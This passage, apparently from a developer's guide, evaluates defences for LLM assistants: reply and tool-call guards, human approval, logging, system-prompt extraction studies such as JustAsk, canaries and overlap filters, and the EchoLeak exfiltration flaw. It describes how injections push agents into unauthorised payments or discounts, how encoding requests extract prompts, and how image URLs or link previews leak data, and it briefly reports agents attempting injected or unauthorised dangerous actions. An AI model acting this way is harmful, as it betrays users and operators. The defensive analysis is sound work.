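A second, slower check on the flagged inputs can reduce the alarms to a manageable number. If it dismisses 95% of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 10% of the real ones, about 250 false alarms and 81 real ones remain, so roughly one in four is real.

### Checking the reply

A check on replies can catch a broken rule whatever caused it, including an ordinary mistake by the model. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) puts this check just before the reply reaches the user, so it can block a bad answer even after an attack has influenced the agent. However, it can't undo the agent's earlier actions. If the assistant issues a 60% discount code and then writes a polite answer about tents, the answer breaks no rule and passes the check. An application that shows replies word by word also has to hold them back until the check is finished, or users may see part of a reply that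 the check later blocks.

Ordinary code is enough to check some rules. *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration for Multimodal Document Generation in Payments Dispute Defense* (2026) describes a system that checks texts for banned terms, personal data and formatting errors, combines the results into a score, and sends low-scoring or high-risk texts to a person. The shop could search replies for any percentage above 10. This would catch an offer of "60% off" but miss a low price that amounts to the same discount.

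Checking rules that depend on meaning requires a model, and many of the available models detect only a fixed list of harms. One of these, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, caught 95.8% of 1,000 harmful replies and flagged none of 300 harmless ones in the test by Waibl and colleagues. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on DynaBench, a set of 543 examples that each come with a developer's own rules. It caught six of the 267 violations, or about 2%. Although it had received the rules, it still classified examples by its built-in categories. A well-rated safety filter would therefore do almost nothing to enforce the shop's discount limit.

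Models that can apply rules written by a developer did much better. On DynaBench, GPT-5.2 caught 74.9% of the violations and DynaGuard-8B, a small specialised model, caught 68.9%. The published figures imply that each wrongly flagged 25 of the 276 harmless examples, or 9%. At that rate, 100,000 harmless replies would produce 9,000 false alarms, too many to block or read. Ordinary replies would probably produce fewer, since DynaBench was designed to target known weaknesses of such models.

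Results depend heavily on the choice of test, as they do for injection classifiers. On the test set that Feng and colleagues built, DynaGuard-8B wrongly flagged about 45% of the harmless examples, while their own AdaGuard-8B wrongly flagged about 3%. On DynaBench, which comes from the same project as DynaGuard, AdaGuard-8B wrongly flagged 21%. A developer can't tell from either test how well a model will apply the shop's rules, and needs to test it on a few hundred of the shop's own replies.

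Some rules are hard for any model to check. *DynaGuard* (2025) gives the example of a rule that the assistant must transfer customers to a person once they have said "representative" four times, and not before. Other rules require the model to connect facts from different turns of a conversation. Developers should leave counting to ordinary code wherever possible. Checking also adds delay. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B took 0.13 seconds per reply, while GPT-5.2 took 1.12 seconds and cost about a dollar per 1,000 replies.

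### Checking the proposed action

A check on actions runs just before an action could cause harm, and it can work regardless of how persuasive the injected text was. But it only covers tool calls. It would not have stopped the Chevrolet chatbot from promising a car for one dollar, because that promise was only text, and it doesn't prevent bad advice about a jacket for the same reason.

The simplest check compares each call with fixed limits. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn a written policy into such limits before launch, and ordinary code then checked every call within microseconds. In AgentDojo's simulated bank, attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded 46.5% of the time. With the limits in place, none of 288 attacks succeeded, mainly because the agent could pay only recipients whom the user had named or the account had paid before. In eight cases the agent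 still made an injected payment, but to someone the account had paid before.

The limits also blocked some legitimate work. When there was no attack, the agent completed 70.8% of its tasks, down from 79.2%, although this difference is very uncertain because there were only 16 tasks. One task was to pay a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself. An attacker's account number would also appear only in a document, so the code couldn't tell the two apart and refused the payment.

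Badly written limits can do more harm than this. In an early draft by Yu and colleagues, a rule requiring the agent to identify the user before doing anything else also blocked the tools that identify the user. A program can find such faults before launch by comparing each rule with the tool descriptions. Other rules pass that comparison but still block real work, so Yu and colleagues also replayed the rules over records of earlier conversations. One rule would have blocked 95.9% of the relevant calls in conversations that had ended successfully. The shop can also replay a new limit over last month's log before turning it on.

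Fixed limits also catch mistakes that no attacker caused. In a simulation of retail customer service with no injections, the unprotected agent broke the written policy in 30.8% of the calls that changed something. The limits reduced this to 6.9%.

Other systems derive the limits from each request. In *Sapien* (2026), a language model writes a policy for the task from the user's request and the tool descriptions before the agent starts work. This allows tighter limits, but only if the request contains enough detail. Yu and colleagues tested a similar system, Progent, on the simulated bank. Attacks still succeeded 5.6% of the time, mostly in two tasks where the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient's account, so the policy couldn't restrict who received the money.

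A language model can also judge each action as it comes up. Anthropic's auto mode gives a second model the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool returns or the agent's explanations. Injected text in a web page therefore can't reach the second model directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision. A quick first stage wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower stage then reasons about the flagged ones, reducing false alarms to 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees.

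The full check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had tried something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The danger in these cases also came from an overeager agent rather than from injection. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous requests, found a significantly higher miss rate, especially because the agent could do damage by editing files, which auto mode didn't check. If the shop checks the tool that issues discount codes, it also has to check any other tool that can change a price.

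Calling a model for every important action takes time. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt such a check, it lengthened the average simulated conversation by 74%. The developer also has to decide what happens when the checking model fails. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), the model-based checks let the action go ahead in that case. This may be acceptable for looking up an order, but the shop should refuse to issue a discount code until the check works again.

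Risky actions can instead require human approval. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes software that pauses the agent before a sensitive tool call until someone approves it. However, people get used to approving requests. In a study in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. They stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells auto mode, so it has an interest in this result, and careful staff might well do better than testers who weren't risking their own work. The decline within a session is still a good reason to ask for approval rarely, for example only for large refunds.

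### A test with agents handling cryptocurrency

*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) tested agents that can spend money and that read text an attacker may have written. Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model each operated a simulated cryptocurrency wallet through the same ten tasks, for a total of 20 episodes. Six of the tasks contained an indirect injection, so 12 of the episodes did too.

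The models themselves resisted in eight of the 12. Both ignored a false invoice and a fake trading venue, and neither paid a bogus fee, although Haiku gave up on that task. Opus also declined a fraudulent giveaway and a request to hand over ownership of a vault. Haiku reported trying to follow both of these injections, but a safety filter in the software running the agent blocked the calls.

In the last two episodes, both models proposed a deposit to a fake bridge, a service that supposedly moves funds between blockchains, after the agents read documentation containing the injection. Neither model objected, probably because the deposit looked just like a legitimate one. A list of permitted destinations stopped it because the check didn't depend on whether the deposit looked plausible. Ghosh's own guard, which simulates each transaction and refuses it if the wallet would lose too much, also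 stopped it. In five scripted versions of the same attack, a language model reviewing the transactions approved the deposit every time.

Ghosh also ran the list on 260 scripted scenarios without an agent. The list prevented the harm in 71.4% of the 140 harmful scenarios and allowed 83.3% of the 120 harmless ones. It wrongly refused all ten trades at an honest venue that was not on the list. Most of the attacks it missed used permitted destinations, for instance by changing a token's fees between the check and the payment. Ghosh's guard, which also enforces limits while the transaction runs, prevented 93.6% of the harm and took a median of 0.16 seconds per check. However, Ghosh designed both the guard and the scenarios.

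Twelve injected episodes are far too few to estimate how often these models resist injection. Ghosh also told the agents, truthfully, that they were working in a research testbed, which may have made them more careful than they would be with real money.

### What to log

A useful log lets someone reconstruct what the model read, what it tried to do and what the software allowed. For each reply, the shop should record the account, the session, the version of the system prompt and the model that answered. It should also record where each part of the context came from, such as the number of a review or the address of a web page, so that it can find other customers whose assistants read the same injected text.

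*LivePI* (2026) describes a check on tool calls whose inputs are worth logging. They include the tool's name and arguments, the estimated cost, the results of any detectors, and whether the session has already handled untrusted content. The shop should also log the decision (allow, review or block), the rule behind it and what the tool then did. Logging the estimated cost is useful because an injection that only wastes computation may not trigger any other check. These logs will contain customers' names and addresses, so they need access limits and their own deletion date.

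Alarm logs can't be used to count the attacks the detector missed. In the example with 1,000,000 inputs, ten injections are among the roughly 995,000 unflagged inputs, and a random sample of 1,000 of those inputs would have about a 1% chance of containing an injection. It is more practical to run known injections through a copy of the application every week and count how many the detector catches.

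### What to do after an alarm

If the alarm concerns a proposed action, the software should refuse the action first and investigate afterwards, but it doesn't have to end the session. In auto mode, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and can look for a safer way to do the task, so a false alarm usually leads only to a retry. An agent under an attacker's influence can also retry, so auto mode stops after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session and asks a person to take over. If nobody is available, it ends the run.

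If incoming text triggered the alarm, the shop should remove the assistant's access to the suspicious review and use the log to find every session in which the assistant read it. The shop shouldn't automatically block the customer's account, because in an indirect injection the customer is a victim. Someone then has to check whether the assistant broke a rule in those sessions, preferably using the checkout records as well as its replies. If it did, the shop can cancel unused codes and correct the bad advice customers received.

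The shop should add each confirmed attack to its tests, along with each false alarm as an example of harmless text. Before adopting a new threshold, it should rerun the detector on all of these cases, because a change that removes one false alarm may also let through attacks that the detector used to catch.

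## Judging and limiting the exposure of a system prompt

In February 2023, within days of Microsoft launching Bing Chat, Stanford student Kevin Liu got the chatbot to print what looked like its system prompt. The text listed dozens of rules, including one against disclosing the chatbot's internal name, Sydney. Microsoft had not published its instructions, and language models easily invent plausible text, including about themselves, so people who saw Liu's screenshots couldn't tell whether Bing Chat had copied its real prompt or made one up.

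Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, obtained nearly the same list with a different approach, which was stronger evidence of a real leak because made-up rules would probably have differed from person to person. Liu's first method then stopped working, but he got the rules again another way. Microsoft spokesperson Caitlin Roulston confirmed to The Verge that the list was genuine and that the company was still adjusting it.

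The students could only check whether their attempts agreed with each other, while Microsoft could compare the screenshots with the original prompt. Anyone who runs an application can make the same comparison and settle a claimed leak in minutes. Researchers who test other companies' products usually can't, so their success rates need careful reading.

### Ways to measure an extraction

Suppose someone posts what they say is the system prompt of the outdoor shop's assistant. The strictest way to compare it with the real prompt is exact match, which counts only an identical copy. Substring match also counts a reply that contains the whole prompt along with other text. A long run of identical words is almost proof of copying, but neither measure counts a translation or a copy with one sentence missing.

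Looser measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which come from research on translation and summarisation, give partial credit for shared words and phrases. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) show how misleading these measures can be in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*. They took an instruction that an agent should open the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them, and scored two mock extractions against it. One told the agent to refuse all of this, and the other described the right task with different wording and formatting.

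| Mock extraction | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite meaning, similar wording | 59.1 | 84.0 | 93.8 | 96.7 |
| Right meaning, different wording | 2.5 | 27.3 | 25.3 | 86.5 |

All four measures prefer the version that gets the rule backwards, including BERTScore, which takes some account of what words mean in context.

Comparing texts by meaning is meant to solve this problem. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with related content get vectors that point in similar directions. Two vectors *a* and *b* are usually compared by their cosine similarity, *a*·*b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖), which is 1 when they point the same way. Two texts on the same subject can score well above zero even if one reveals nothing about the other, and the size of this effect depends on the embedding model. A similarity of 0.7 is therefore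 hard to interpret without knowing how a harmless, generic text would score.

Li and colleagues add a measure of key terms. A language model lists the distinctive terms in the true prompt, such as tool names and constraints, and the score is the share of them that appear in the extracted text. The score ignores filler, but an extraction that reverses a rule could still include every key term, so a person also has to read the result.

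An outsider who doesn't have the real system prompt can only check whether repeated attempts to extract it agree, as Liu and von Hagen did. Agreement is good evidence that the model didn't invent the text at random, but much weaker evidence that the text isn't a stock description of itself that the model gives everyone.

The shop has the real prompt, so it can use a simpler test. It lists the facts in the prompt that an outsider couldn't guess, such as the 25% discount staff may offer on last season's stock and the names of the assistant's tools. It then counts how many of these the posted text states correctly. A text that only calls the assistant friendly, helpful and honest scores zero, even if it looks convincing.

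### JustAsk and its 41 models

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the broadest recent claim of success. Their program, JustAsk, is a coding agent that questions another model and learns from the replies which approach to try next. In January 2026 they gave it 20 attempts at each of 41 commercial models, and they report that it succeeded with all of them.

JustAsk judges whether a system prompt has been extracted by how well the attempts agree. It measured how similar the answers were when one approach was repeated, and how similar they were across different approaches. The average of the two similarities is the consistency score, and 0.7 or more counts as an extraction. The success rate depends heavily on this threshold, falling from 90.2% at 0.75 to 73.2% at 0.80 and 46.3% at 0.85.

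Zheng and colleagues also graded the system prompts they extracted from the 41 models. They rated one (2%), from xAI's Grok, as verbatim, 12 (29%) as strong paraphrase with specific rules and priorities, and 28 (68%) as weak paraphrase with only a basic identity and general guidelines.

Zheng and colleagues compared two of their extractions with known text. JustAsk's version of Grok's system prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI had published. For Claude Code, other people had recovered the prompts by taking apart the software package. JustAsk's version of one helper agent's prompt had a similarity of 0.94 to that text, with the same read-only restrictions. JustAsk can clearly recover real prompts, but both of these were easy cases. The researchers think xAI designed Grok to be open about its instructions, and Claude Code's main agent revealed its own prompt when they simply asked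 for it.

Their other check is less convincing. They argue that the extracted texts have the structure expected from earlier research, and say that 91% contain explicit priorities between instructions. But their full results show such priorities for only 12 of the 41 models. Even if all five Claude Code agents had them too, that would be 17 of 46, or 37%. A model that made up a system prompt would probably give it the expected structure anyway.

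JustAsk did less well on five finished products, with up to 15 attempts at each. The text it recovered had an average similarity of 0.70 to the reference prompts. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, reached 0.87, while Cursor, Perplexity, Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI were all between 0.62 and 0.68. Gemini CLI and Codex CLI have public source code, so their true prompts are available. Zheng and colleagues don't explain where they got the reference text for the other three. If 0.7 were the pass mark here as well, only the Gemini CLI result would count as an extraction.

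A controlled comparison gives better evidence that prompts leak. Zheng and colleagues placed a known prompt of 1,168 tokens in four models and allowed three attempts. Raccoon, an older, fixed collection of attacks, reached similarities of 0.95 on DeepSeek V3 and 0.94 on Gemini Flash, which probably means nearly complete copies. It reached 0.76 on Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.70 on GPT-4o. JustAsk ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 across the four models and clearly beat Raccoon only on GPT-4o.

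### Generic answers that look like leaks

Most assistants describe themselves similarly because their providers train them towards the same aims. Of the texts that Zheng and colleagues collected, 96% mention avoiding harm, 91% helpfulness and 89% truthfulness. A model could produce such a description from its training, without a system prompt.

The paper's own example of a success, in which two approaches each get an answer from a model, illustrates the problem. Both answers name the company that made the model, list principles such as safety and honesty, and mention refusing harmful or illegal requests. Their similarity is 0.891, which Zheng and colleagues count as a successful extraction with high confidence. But everything in the parts they quote could appear in a description of almost any assistant.

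The models' mistakes about their own origins support the same conclusion. Eleven of the 41 named the wrong developer. Step3, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI as its developer depending on the approach, and still passed with a consistency score of 0.77. StepFun is unlikely to have written a system prompt that credits a competitor. Zheng and colleagues sensibly attribute the mistakes to training data that contained other models' output, but this explanation implies that at least part of these "extracted prompts" came from training.

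It is also unclear what there was to extract from many of the 41 models. JustAsk reached them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers. A developer who uses a model this way normally writes the system prompt, and some providers add nothing of their own. When JustAsk questioned Claude Opus 4.5, the model described its principles but denied having a document it could quote. That may have been true, although after later attempts JustAsk counted the model among its 41 successes.

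Zheng and colleagues defend agreement as a measure by citing tests with known prompts, where it had a correlation of 0.94 with similarity to the true text. Because all of those tests had a hidden prompt, they don't measure how often agreement would indicate a leak when there was no prompt.

The tester can answer that question with a control, by putting the same questions to the same model without its system prompt and scoring the answers against the removed prompt. Suppose the shop's assistant scores 0.74 with its prompt and 0.66 without it. Only the difference of 0.08 is evidence of a leak, and the tester should look for the particular facts that account for it. Zheng and colleagues report no such control, so generic self-description could pass their test, and it probably accounts for many of the 28 weak results.

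### Extraction from agents

Li and colleagues found the same weakness in other people's measures when they tested agents. One test prompt defined a stock-control assistant for a warehouse. The assistant answered one extraction attempt with an empty stock report and a note that it didn't have the requested information. This response revealed the report's format but none of the assistant's rules, yet its similarity to the true prompt was 82.9 out of 100. An extraction that recovered all the rules scored 85.2. The key-term measure separated the two properly, scoring the first 43% and the second 100%.

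They then tried six extraction methods on six agents that operate phones, websites or desktop computers. Such agents often show the user only their final actions, so an attacker sees much less text than in a chat. In 24 of the 36 combinations, the extracted text contained none of the key terms but still had a similarity score between 53 and 74. JustAsk's 0.70 on finished products falls within this range. The two studies used different embedding models, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but a score of that size doesn't prove that anything specific leaked.

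Their own method did best, recovering an average of 32% of the key terms on the six agents and 31% on 150 chatbot prompts. Results for the agents ranged from 77% on one phone agent to 4% on a web agent with very long tool descriptions. All of these systems ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. In separate tests, an existing attack also recovered less as prompts became longer and as the application hid more of the model's intermediate output. Hiding that output is therefore an easy way for an operator to reduce leakage, though it makes the agent harder for honest users to follow.

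### Instructions that forbid disclosure

The obvious defence is to tell the model to keep its instructions private. Zheng and colleagues tested three versions of a prompt on four models: one with no protection, one with a plain instruction not to share the configuration, and one that described the known types of attack and how to respond to them. The scores measure similarity to the true prompt, so lower is better.

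| Model | No protection | Plain instruction | Description of known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain instruction reduced the average by 6% and the longer one by 18%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the first is nearly useless and the second helpful but incomplete, since every score stayed above 0.5. The "true prompts" in this test were general statements about helpfulness, safety and honesty that they had assembled from their earlier extractions. A model that refused to disclose its prompt but described its values might well score above 0.5 against such a text. The table therefore supports the ranking of the three versions better than it supports any claim about how much text leaked.

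Similarity scores can also understate how well a defence works. When Li and colleagues added a plain instruction to their chatbot prompts, the similarity achieved by their strongest attack fell only from 81 to 73, but the share of key terms it recovered fell from 50% to 15%. Measured by key terms, the instruction removed most of the useful content, even though its effect on similarity makes it look almost as weak as it did to Zheng and colleagues. But nobody had adapted the attack to the instruction, so a determined attacker could probably recover more.

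The wording of the instruction matters too. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, wrote 80 system prompts containing made-up secrets, such as access keys. They kept the 46 whose contents every model refused to reveal when asked directly. When they requested the same contents as a formatting or encoding task, the models often stopped refusing.

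As a defence, a reasoning model rewrote each system prompt once before use. The new version stated that the assistant must not reveal the secret in whole, in part or in a form that would let someone reconstruct it, and that this rule outranked any other request. It did not list particular attacks. The table gives the average leak rate for three structured formats, the most effective type of request, calculated from the published rate for each.

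| Model | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 81% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 36% |
| Mistral Small | 70% | 16% |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 70% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54% | 6% |
| Granite 4.0 H-Small | 54% | 20% |

The rewriting helped every model, but by very different amounts. Llama 3 8B leaked slightly more often afterwards with three of the four types of character encoding. Comparisons between models need some caution, because the published rates for Mistral Small, Phi and Granite fit samples of about 30 prompts rather than 46. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, found similarly uneven results from placing protective reminders before and after the user's message. Against one attack, the reminders reduced complete copies of the system prompt from 73% to 28% on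 GPT-2 but only from 95% to 90% on Qwen 2.5.

Sahu and colleagues had a judge model decide, yes or no, whether a system prompt had leaked. A paraphrased rule or a fragment counted as a leak, even without the planted secret. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that this puts a hint and a full copy in the same category. This broad definition may also explain an apparent contradiction with Zheng and colleagues, who dropped planted keys from their own defence test because JustAsk rarely extracted them. Sahu and colleagues used the same model to rewrite the prompts and judge the results, and they didn't measure whether the stricter prompts made the assistants less useful.

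The shop can improve on this with little effort by counting separately how often a reply contains a secret value, a specific rule or only a general description, and by rerunning its ordinary customer questions after each change. A longer instruction also makes every reply cost more. The version with known attacks has about 2,500 characters, or roughly 600 tokens, which would add about 30% to the shop's usual 2,000 tokens per answer.

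### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique marker that a developer places in confidential text so that its appearance elsewhere reveals a leak. The shop might add a line of 16 random letters to its system prompt. A normal reply to a customer would not contain this string, so the host application can block any reply that does. The shop can also search the web for the string periodically, in case someone has posted the prompt.

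False alarms from the canary are practically impossible, since there are about 4 × 10²² strings of 16 letters, whereas most alarms from an injection classifier may be false. If the shop changes the string with each version of the prompt, a posted copy also shows which version leaked and roughly when. The string must not give access to anything, because it will leak along with the rest of the prompt.

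The weakness of canaries is that they miss some leaks. A canary at the end of the prompt won't appear in a reply that copies only the first half, so a long prompt needs several, one in each part that matters. A summary or paraphrase will leave the canary out. Some of the encodings tested by Sahu and colleagues would also change its letters, so a plain search would miss it. The application can undo common encodings before it searches, but developers can't anticipate every encoding. Of the 41 results from JustAsk, only the verbatim one from Grok would likely have included a canary.

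### Overlap filters

An overlap filter compares each reply with the system prompt and blocks or edits the reply if they share too much text. For example, the shop could block any reply that shares eight consecutive words with the prompt. This covers the whole prompt, not just the places with a marker. But it can cause false alarms, because system prompts often contain text that customers should see, such as the returns policy. The developer should exclude that text and test the filter on last month's replies before using it.

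Nayan and colleagues tested a filter of this type on four small open models, with two attacks that adjust to the replies they get.

| Measure of leakage, range over both attacks and four models | No defence | Overlap filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reply is an exact copy of the prompt | 73–95% | 0–19% |
| Reply contains the whole prompt | 74–98% | 9–33% |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.81–0.99 | 0.33–0.63 |

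The filter removed most of the copies, but a good deal of meaning still got through. A paraphrase may be enough for an attacker. Suppose the shop's assistant tells a customer that the people in the store can knock a quarter off older jackets. The reply shares hardly any words with the prompt's note about 25% on last season's stock, but it reveals the only part of the prompt worth hiding.

Another defence in the same test, PromptKeeper, estimates statistically whether the hidden prompt influenced a reply. If so, it has the model answer again with a dummy prompt. Exact copies fell to 1% or less, and similarity fell to between 0.01 and 0.22. PromptKeeper handles paraphrase much better than an overlap filter. But it needs statistics from inside the generation process, which a developer who rents a model may not be able to get, and the second answer costs extra.

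The shop can write specific checks for the few facts that matter most. A search for "25%" will miss "a quarter", but it would catch many paraphrases that an overlap filter lets through. If the list of such facts grows long, the developer should probably consider whether they need to be in the prompt.

### Scoring queries across a conversation

A filter on replies acts only when a reply is about to be sent. Nayan and colleagues built a detector called AdvGuard that looks for extraction attempts in the user's messages, including attempts spread over many messages that each seem harmless. Its input doesn't include the system prompt or the replies.

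AdvGuard first scores each message separately with a small classifier and blocks those with a high score. It links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one in the session if their similarity is above a threshold set with 10,000 harmless messages. Someone who keeps rephrasing the same request builds up a large group of strongly linked messages. When a group has at least 30 messages and stands out statistically, a second classifier classifies the pattern of links as looking like extraction or like ordinary repetition, such as a user polishing a letter. If the pattern looks like extraction, AdvGuard refuses all further messages in the session.

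When one message in ten was an attack, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the attack messages and wrongly flagged 0% to 3.4% of the harmless ones. When the harmless messages came from real multi-turn conversations, it caught all the attack messages and wrongly flagged 1.3% to 3.4% of the harmless ones. The message classifier alone caught 69% of attack messages in the multi-turn tests and wrongly flagged up to 18% of harmless messages. Prompt Guard 2 caught only about 35% of the messages from one attack. AdvGuard added an average of 0.03 seconds per message.

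AdvGuard also worked against the two adaptive attacks. No more than 1% of replies were exact copies of the prompt, at most 9% contained the whole prompt, and similarity was between 0.02 and 0.25. The tests used small open models, the oldest of them GPT-2, and only English messages.

The threshold of 30 messages is a serious limit in practice. JustAsk needed an average of 2.8 turns for what it counted as a success, and a single request was enough for 33 of its 41 models. The longest extraction that Zheng and colleagues describe took 11 turns. Attacks this short would end before AdvGuard began to compare messages, so only its first classifier could stop them. In a separate test of single requests, that classifier caught at least 95% of the attack messages, which is encouraging, though the attacks came from published collections.

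An attacker can also spread requests over several accounts. Nayan and colleagues exclude this from their claims, along with attacks that arrive through retrieved documents and tools. AdvGuard would therefore not detect an injection in one of the shop's product reviews, but a canary or an overlap filter could still catch the resulting reply.

At the shop's volume of messages, a rate of 3.4% would mean 3,400 false alarms a week, and AdvGuard might cut off a customer who has only asked about tent sizes in many different ways. It would be safer for the shop to check the session's replies for leaked text after an alarm. AdvGuard doesn't process those replies, so its alarm doesn't show whether anything leaked.

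### Secrecy and openness

With defences this uneven, a developer should plan for the prompt to become public. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* states that a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control, and that credentials don't belong in it. The 2026 guidance applies this to all hidden context. According to SC Media, it advises developers to assume that people could discover such text, keep passwords and tokens out of it, and never rely on it alone to control access or enforce a policy.

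The reasoning is that a leaked prompt does serious harm only if the application was already badly designed. In the 2025 entry, OWASP says the real risk is sensitive data stored in the prompt and permission checks that developers have delegated to the model. Suppose the shop's prompt tells the assistant to show an order only to the customer who placed it. If that instruction is the only protection, the shop has a serious problem even if nobody reads the prompt, because an injection might override the instruction. The software that looks up orders should check the customer's identity and return only that customer's orders. The instruction can stay in the prompt as a reminder.

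The same reasoning applies to discounts. The checkout should enforce the 10% limit, and the note about 25% should move to the staff handbook, since the assistant doesn't need it to answer customers. Access keys belong in the host application, which can use them to run a tool without putting them in the context. After these changes, someone who read a full copy of the prompt would learn little more than how the shop wants its assistant to talk.

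Some companies publish their system prompts. Anthropic has done so for its Claude apps since August 2024. xAI began to publish Grok's in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to the prompt had made Grok bring up racial violence in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Publication lets outsiders check what a company has told its model and notice when that changes. It also makes it pointless to extract the published part and gives researchers the true text to compare extracted prompts with. A published prompt may still leave out parts of the context, such as tool descriptions.

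The argument for secrecy is mainly commercial. Li and colleagues treat system prompts as valuable intellectual property, and a small company that has spent months refining one may not want to give it to competitors. Secrecy can also slow down an attacker who would otherwise read the rules before starting. Neither reason conflicts with OWASP's advice, because a developer can keep a prompt private and still make sure that its publication would cause annoyance at most.

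### What a leak still costs

Even a well-designed prompt can help an attacker. Tool descriptions reveal what an agent can do, and rules about exceptions suggest which stories might get it to make one. Zheng and colleagues obtained prompts from finished products and found that they included rules against jailbreaking and the limits of content filters. They regard extraction as the first stage of a longer attack.

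It is harder to establish how much a leaked prompt helps an attacker. Li and colleagues tested an injection that tried to make a chatbot print a set phrase. It succeeded 13% of the time without an extracted prompt and between 41% and 77% of the time with one, depending on the extraction method. But the method that produced the 41% recovered only 0.3% of the key terms, so accurate knowledge of the prompt can hardly explain the rise from 13%. The injection was also worded differently in the two conditions, which may account for much of the increase. A fair test would keep the wording the same and include a made-up prompt for comparison.

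OWASP points out that people can work out many of an application's rules from its behaviour, without a leak of the system prompt. A customer who asks the shop's assistant for 5%, 10% and 15% off will discover the discount limit in three messages.

The direct cost of a leak depends on what the prompt contained. Suppose the 25% note leaks before the shop removes it, and each month 50 buyers of last season's stock use it to get 25% off an $80 item instead of 10%. The shop loses $12 on each of these sales, or $600 a month. A leaked access key could cost far more, and the shop would have to cancel and replace it at once, because rewriting the prompt doesn't disable a key that someone has already copied.

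A false claim can also harm the shop. If someone posts an invented prompt that tells the assistant to hide product faults, customers may believe it. The shop can compare the post with its saved prompt versions and say that the text is fake, but if it keeps the real prompt secret, customers have to take its word for that. Publishing the real prompt would be more convincing, provided that it contains nothing the shop would regret showing.

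## Finding and stopping leaks of confidential documents and messages

A developer can rewrite a system prompt so that leaking it does little harm, but an assistant that answers questions about contracts, customer records or mail has to read the real documents and messages.

### Three conditions for a leak

An injection can leak confidential documents or messages if the assistant can read them, also reads text that an outsider can write, and produces something that can reach that outsider. An outsider here is anyone not entitled to the material, which can include a colleague. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, expects the same attack to appear wherever a system combines these three conditions.

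In a direct injection, one person can meet the last two conditions. For example, a stranger types to the shop's assistant and reads another customer's address in the reply. In an indirect injection, the attacker never sees the conversation, so the confidential text has to reach them another way, often inside a web address. When a browser requests a page or an image, it sends the full web address to the server, and whoever runs that server can read any text the model has put there. A link sends nothing until someone clicks it, but browsers normally load images automatically.

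### Reviewing an application

Suppose the shop adds a second assistant, for staff only. It searches the sources below, writes documents and sends email. The review starts by listing the sources the assistant reads and who can write to each one.

| Source | Confidential content | Outsiders who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Support mailbox | Complaints, addresses | Anyone who sends an email |
| Customer records | Names, addresses, orders | Customers, in their delivery notes |
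| Supplier contracts | Prices and terms | Suppliers, who draft some of them |
| Product reviews | None | Anyone with an account |

Each of the first three sources meets two of the conditions on its own. A reviewer who asks only who can open a source can easily overlook this. For example, anyone can send messages to the support mailbox, even though only staff can open it.

The next list covers the ways private text can leave the assistant. There are at least four: images in its replies, links in its replies, the documents it saves and the mail it sends. Other software can add more. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) describes how chat systems such as Slack and Discord fetch any address posted in a chat to show a preview. If a chatbot posts an address that contains private text, the preview sends the text out without a click. The security researcher Johann Rehberger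 pointed out that applications posting to Slack can switch these previews off, so the shop would also do this.

The reviewer then removes or guards one of the three conditions. The shop could answer outside mail with a separate assistant that has no access to contracts. It could exclude outside mail from any search that includes contracts. Or it could restrict how data can leave, for example by letting the assistant send mail only to staff.

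Restricting the ways data can leave the system usually reduces its usefulness the least, but it works only if the list of those ways is complete. A system with three confidential sources, four sources that outsiders can write to and five ways out (counting previews) has 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 possible leak paths. Closing one way out removes 12 of them, and an attacker needs only one of the remaining 48.

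### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers office workers' questions using their organisation's files and messages. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot leak this material by sending an employee one email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished its fix in May and Aim Labs published the finding on 11 June. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is publicly listed as CVE-2025-32711.

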